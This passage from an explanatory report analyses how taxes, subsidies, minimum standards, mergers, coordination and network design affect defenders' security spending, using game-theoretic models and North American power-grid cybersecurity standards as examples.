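If each unit of protection costs 1, the two firms in a row allow a fair comparison of total costs, including expected losses. A single owner would buy 3.0 units, all for the first link, at a total cost of 4.0. If the firms choose their own spending, firm 1 buys 2.3 units and firm 2 buys none. They under-invest, but they spend everything on the right link, and the total cost is 4.3, or 8 per cent above the optimum. If each firm instead has a fixed budget of 1.5 for its own entrance, they spend the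 optimal 3.0 between them, but the total cost is 5.7, or 43 per cent above the optimum. Expected losses alone are 2.7 times those at the optimum.

Fixed budgets do better when the main problem is that defenders compete to divert the attacker. In the system of 64 unconnected targets, eight or more defenders with no spending limit paid 64 to prevent a loss of 10. Had they shared a total budget of 10, their total cost could not have exceeded 20, however badly they placed the money.

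## Remedies: taxes, subsidies, standards, mergers and coordination

A regulator can tax protection, subsidise it, require a minimum level of it, merge the defenders or help them coordinate. A remedy that works when defenders protect too little does harm when they protect too much, so the regulator needs to know which is happening.

### A tax or a subsidy

Economists who study contagion usually recommend subsidies, because defenders ignore the benefit their protection gives others. Bachrach and colleagues recommend a tax if the attacker sees each defender's protection, because defenders then overspend to divert the attack. They accept the case for a subsidy when attacks are random.

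The example with three security levels shows that the price of protection matters too. Having both defenders at level 1 is best at every price in the table.

| Cost of each level | Levels the defenders choose | Remedy | Cost per defender before | Cost per defender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Both choose 2 | Tax of 0.10 per level | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.35 | Both choose 1 | None needed | 0.73 | 0.73 |
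| 0.55 | Both choose 1, or both choose 0 | Subsidy of 0.10 per level | 0.93 or 1 | 0.93 |

These figures assume that the regulator returns the tax revenue to the defenders and collects the subsidy money from them. Each remedy works by moving the price into the range from 0.28 to 0.50, where the only equilibrium is for both defenders to choose level 1.

The same remedies do harm at some costs of protection. If each level of protection costs 0.35 and the regulator pays 0.15 of it, both defenders move to level 2, and the cost per defender rises from 0.73 to 0.92. If each level costs 0.55 and the regulator adds a tax of 0.10, neither defender buys any protection, and each loses 1.

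### What it costs to misjudge the regime

The document-sharing model of de Witte and colleagues, in which over-investment turns into under-investment as exposure rises, makes it possible to calculate the right rate. Suppose that each defender has one target and pays a tax *t* per unit of coverage. With *q*\* as the optimal coverage, the tax that leads the defenders to choose it is

*t* = (1 − *q*\*) × *D*(*m* − *D*)/(*ωm*) − (*D* − 1)/*m*.

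The first term is the harm a defender does to others by diverting attacks to them, and the second is the benefit to others from limiting the damage. If the benefit is larger, *t* is negative and the right policy is a subsidy. At the turning point, *t* is zero.

The table applies this to the two systems of 12 targets from before, with *α* = 1 and *ω* = 10.

| | Weak interdependence (*P* = 0.1) | Strong interdependence (*P* = 0.8) |
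|---|---|---|
| Best coverage | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Coverage with no policy | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Price of anarchy with no policy | 1.01 | 1.36 |
| Right policy | Tax of 0.05 | Subsidy of 0.70 |
| Coverage under the other system's policy | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Price of anarchy under the other system's policy | 2.28 | 1.42 |

The wrong subsidy more than doubles total cost in the weakly connected system, where the defenders had already been investing nearly the right amount. The wrong tax does less damage because it is small.

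A regulator who cannot tell which system it faces, and thinks both equally likely, should choose a subsidy between zero and the full amount. A subsidy of about 0.33 leads to coverage of about 0.5 in either system. The expected waste is then 0.61, compared with 1.06 with no policy and 1.23 with the full subsidy.

The rates also depend on the attacker. If *ω* is 1, the right tax in the weakly connected system rises to 1.34 and the right subsidy in the other system falls to 0.40.

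### Minimum standards

A minimum standard can only raise protection, so it suits contagion, where one weak party can expose many others. This happened in the 2016 attempt to steal about $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank through SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment orders. Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, in *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, cite reports that the bank the thieves entered through had no firewall and used second-hand $10 routers.

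Kunreuther and Heal's model of two airlines shows how the effect of a mandate depends on the cost of screening bags. If neither airline screens, their combined expected loss is 560.

- At a screening cost of 185 each, a mandate lowers their total cost to 370. The regulator could later withdraw it, because each airline would continue to screen as long as the other did.
- At 240 each, it lowers total cost to 480, but the regulator has to enforce it permanently, because each airline would gain by stopping.
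- At 300 each, it raises total cost to 600.

When attack diversion is the main problem, a standard can force defenders to overprotect. In the earlier example of 64 unconnected targets, each worth 10 and costing 1 to guard, two defenders choose their coverage at random. Without a standard, they choose between 0 and 0.31, at a total cost of 20. If the regulator requires coverage of at least 0.5, each defender has to spend at least 16, but the one with the lower coverage still attracts the attack. They therefore keep competing, now between 0.5 and 0.66, and total cost rises to 42, more than four times the optimum.

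### The standards for the North American power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Companies have to classify their control centres, power plants and transmission facilities as high, medium or low impact, according to Utility Dive. Regulators can therefore demand more security where a failure would do more harm to others.

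Recent changes have raised the minimum for low-impact systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that NERC studied the risk from these systems and proposed a stricter standard, CIP-003-11, in December 2024. FERC (2026) approved it in March 2026. The rule requires operators to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login information in transit, and detect malicious communications to or between sites that outsiders can reach over a network.

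The standard is meant to counter a coordinated attack through many small systems, like the one on Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025. The owner of a small wind farm loses little if the farm fails, and has little reason to consider what would happen to the grid if many failed together.

Most of the models can't show whether such a standard is worthwhile, because they allow only one attack. In Lou and colleagues' simulations of power networks, many separate defenders mostly over-invested, which would count against a general minimum. But an attacker who can strike many sites at once is harder to divert, and the combined harm may be much larger than the sum of the owners' individual losses.

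Other changes affect how damage spreads and who has to comply:

- In June 2025, FERC approved a standard for monitoring activity inside operators' networks, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that a revised version followed in August 2026. Such monitoring could stop an intruder who has already entered, which the simulations assume is impossible.
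- In July 2026, FERC told NERC to propose reliability standards for data centres and other large computing loads, as reported by Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.
- In September 2026, FERC approved a new standard for physical security, with a deadline of October 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved*.

A minimum standard takes time to reach everyone. An earlier rule for low-impact systems came into force only in April 2026, after FERC allowed a three-year delay because there were so many systems and equipment was scarce.

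Standards also depend on knowing who makes the decisions. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises a staff report on that year's audits. The report found generators running before their owners had registered them, shared control centres rated as low impact, and affiliates and outside vendors controlling groups of generators. Many registered owners may therefore depend on one vendor, and a breach of that vendor could reach all their plants. In March 2026 FERC approved a new definition of "control center", intended to help companies identify such high-risk assets.

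### Mergers

In the symmetric models, merging defenders always brings investment closer to the optimum or leaves it unchanged. But if the reversal in Lou and colleagues' simulations holds, a partial merger can make matters worse. A regulator who starts with one owner per target and merges owners step by step may then get the worst results partway through, before reaching the best outcome.

In the earlier example, twelve targets form two groups, and damage never spreads between the groups. Twelve separate owners guard every target, at the optimal total cost of 3.6. If one company buys the whole group of five and some targets from the group of seven, while the other owners stay separate, it has two options. It can either guard all its targets, or leave the five unguarded and give its other targets coverage of only 0.28, so that the attacker strikes one of the partly covered targets.

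| Targets bought from the group of seven | Company's cost if it guards everything | Company's cost if it leaves them exposed | Total cost for all owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.53 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.27 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 3.6 |

If the company owns up to three targets in the larger group, it saves money by leaving them exposed, because the other owners in that group bear most of the damage. If it owned four or more, it would bear enough of the damage itself that it would guard everything.

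The harmful mergers are also profitable, so companies could make them without any encouragement. By buying one target from the larger group, the company lowers the cost of its holdings from 1.8 to 0.8, while the other six owners together lose about 2.6. Instead of blocking the merger, the regulator could require the company to guard that one exposed target, at a cost of 0.3, which would be enough for every owner to protect everything again.

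Before approving a merger, a regulator would therefore need to know more than the number of defenders:

- **How far damage spreads.** The study of NotPetya's effects on the customers of the firms it hit is one model for measuring this.
- **How easily attackers switch targets.** The study of car trackers in Mexico measured this by counting the thefts that moved to other states.
- **Which targets would harm other owners most if breached, and who would own them after the merger.** In the example, the same company is harmless with four targets in the larger group and harmful with three.

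### Joint defence without a merger

Separate defenders can also plan their protection together. In *Defense coordination in security games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues give the example of two countries' security agencies patrolling the same border. Planning together would keep the agencies from sending patrols to the same place at once.

Coordination is difficult because the parties care about different targets. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) study schemes in which defenders pool a fixed number of patrols and a central authority decides where they go, and ask which desirable properties such schemes can have. A scheme is *efficient* if no change to its plan could help one defender without hurting another.

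| What the scheme has to achieve | Result |
|---|---|
| Every defender does at least as well as in its best equilibrium without coordination | Impossible in general |
| Every defender does at least as well as in its worst equilibrium, and none gains by lying about its preferences | Impossible with three or more targets |
| Every defender does at least as well as in its worst equilibrium, the plan is efficient, and none gains by departing from it | Impossible in general |
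| Every defender does at least as well as in its worst equilibrium, and the plan is efficient | Always possible, and quick to compute |

The first result follows from a game with two defenders and two targets. Both targets are fully protected, but the attacker still strikes one. Each defender does best in the equilibrium where the attacker strikes the target that the other defender cares about more, and no plan can give both defenders their best outcome.

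The second result uses a theorem from voting theory. With three or more options, any rule that can select every option and under which nobody gains by lying always follows one person's preferences. A defender whose preferences conflict with that person's may do worse than it would without coordination.

The scheme that works first computes an equilibrium without coordination. For each target, it then considers the plans that would make the attacker strike that target and leave no defender worse off than in the equilibrium, and finds the one with the highest total benefit. It chooses the best of these plans across all targets. The defenders have to report their preferences honestly and hand over control of their patrols. A simpler version also removes any reason to lie in the special case where the parties already know the existing equilibrium and each defender's ranking of the targets does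 not depend on how well protected the targets are.

*Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, by Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, reaches a more hopeful result for almost the same game. A coalition of all the defenders can always be stable, meaning that no group of them would gain by leaving, and a computer can quickly find a plan that keeps it stable. The plan makes all the protected targets equally attractive to the attacker. Each defender in turn adds protection where it would most dislike an attack, until its resources run out.

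The two papers differ mainly in how they assume the remaining defenders respond when others break away. Gan and colleagues assume that the remaining defenders continue with the agreed plan. Mutzari and colleagues assume that they join forces against those who leave, and count a departure as successful only if everyone who leaves gains, however the others respond. Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of retaliation may not be credible, since punishing a former partner could also hurt the defenders who do it.

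Other questions about coalitions are hard to answer:

- Deciding whether any arrangement other than the full coalition is stable is NP-hard, even with two defenders.
- Checking whether one particular group would gain by leaving is quick.
- Checking every possible group takes time that doubles with each additional type of defender, so it is practical only if there are few types. Mutzari and colleagues leave open whether a fast general method exists.

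Both papers assume that damage does not spread and that defenders have fixed resources. They therefore show how coordination could improve where defenders place their protection, but not whether it would correct the amount.

### Changing the network

A planner may be able to change the links between defenders instead of changing their incentives directly. In the model of Cerdeiro and colleagues, a designer chooses the network, and each member then decides whether to buy perfect protection. An attacker strikes one member. If that member is unprotected, the attack destroys it and every unprotected member linked to it by a path of unprotected members. In the examples below, each survivor gains 1 for itself and 1 for every other survivor it is still connected to, directly or indirectly, so members benefit from being connected.

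Suppose there are six members and protection costs 1.5. Full protection is best and gives a total benefit of 27 after costs. The table shows possible outcomes in three networks.

| Network | Possible total benefit |
|---|---|
| Every member has a link to every other | 27 or 0 |
| A star: one central member has links to the other five | 27 or 23.5 |
| A central member has links to a group of three and a group of two, and each group has links among its own members | 27 |

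In the first network, a member that buys protection alone survives alone, which is worth only 1, so all the members may go without it. In the third, the central member always buys protection, because that saves at least three members. The attacker then prefers to attack the group of three, so its members protect themselves, and the members of the group of two then do the same. This is a planned version of the tipping that Heal and Kunreuther describe. It requires a sparse network with one member whose protection separates the others.

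Over-investment requires the opposite approach. Suppose that 17 members form a star and protection costs 11 each. Protecting only the centre would be best, with a total benefit of 245, but there is also an equilibrium in which everybody buys protection to avoid being the victim, and the benefit is only 102. If the designer creates a star of 12 and a separate group of five, the attacker prefers to destroy the group of five. The outer members of the star then no longer need protection, so only its centre buys any, and the total benefit is 133 despite the loss of the five.

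Cerdeiro and colleagues report that this works for any cost between 10 and 16, but the upper limit seems too high. The centre of a star of 12 gains only 12 by surviving, so it would not pay more than 12 for protection.

In the model, the benefit per member keeps growing with the size of the network, so the right design removes almost all of the loss from separate decisions when the network is large. This assumes a designer who can choose every link, which may be realistic for a company's computer network but not for an existing power grid.

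The advice also depends on the attacker. Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal (2015), in *Contagion Risk and Network Design*, find that when attacks are random, over-investment disappears and the remedy for under-investment may be a dense network instead of a sparse one. Under random attacks, members buy protection only if they are sufficiently exposed to infection from others, and more links increase that exposure.

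### Sharing information

A regulator may need to encourage one kind of security spending while discouraging another. Bono argues that companies defending themselves with AI spend too much on private defence and contribute too little to shared threat data. If so, the right policy would shift money from private defence to shared data.

Bono's formal model has one defender with several *attack surfaces*, the places where an intruder could get in. The defender can link warning signs from different surfaces, so that a suspicious login in one place helps it detect an attack in another. In his benchmark case, the defender has a fixed capacity for analysing warnings and divides it among the surfaces. Bono calculates the ratio of how much a little more attack spending raises the risk to how much a little more defence spending lowers it. With ten surfaces, this ratio is ten times as high with no linking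 as with full linking. A tenth of full linking nearly halves the ratio compared with no linking.

Linking warnings from different organisations could reveal attack campaigns that none would notice alone. But each contributor bears the full cost of sharing and receives only part of the benefit. If contributing costs a firm 1 and lowers the expected loss of each of 50 firms by 0.1, the firms gain 5 altogether, but the contributor gains only 0.1, so it has no reason to share.

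Bono bases the claim about private defence on the diversion effect in Acemoglu and colleagues' work, and the claim about shared data on the standard economic argument about goods that benefit everyone. He does not derive either claim from a model with many defenders.

Bono notes that shared data does not prevent the initial breach when an attacker compromises a supplier whose software then reaches its customers automatically, though it can help those customers detect what the attacker does next. He also expects determined attackers to respond to better detection by switching to simpler attacks that leave fewer traces.
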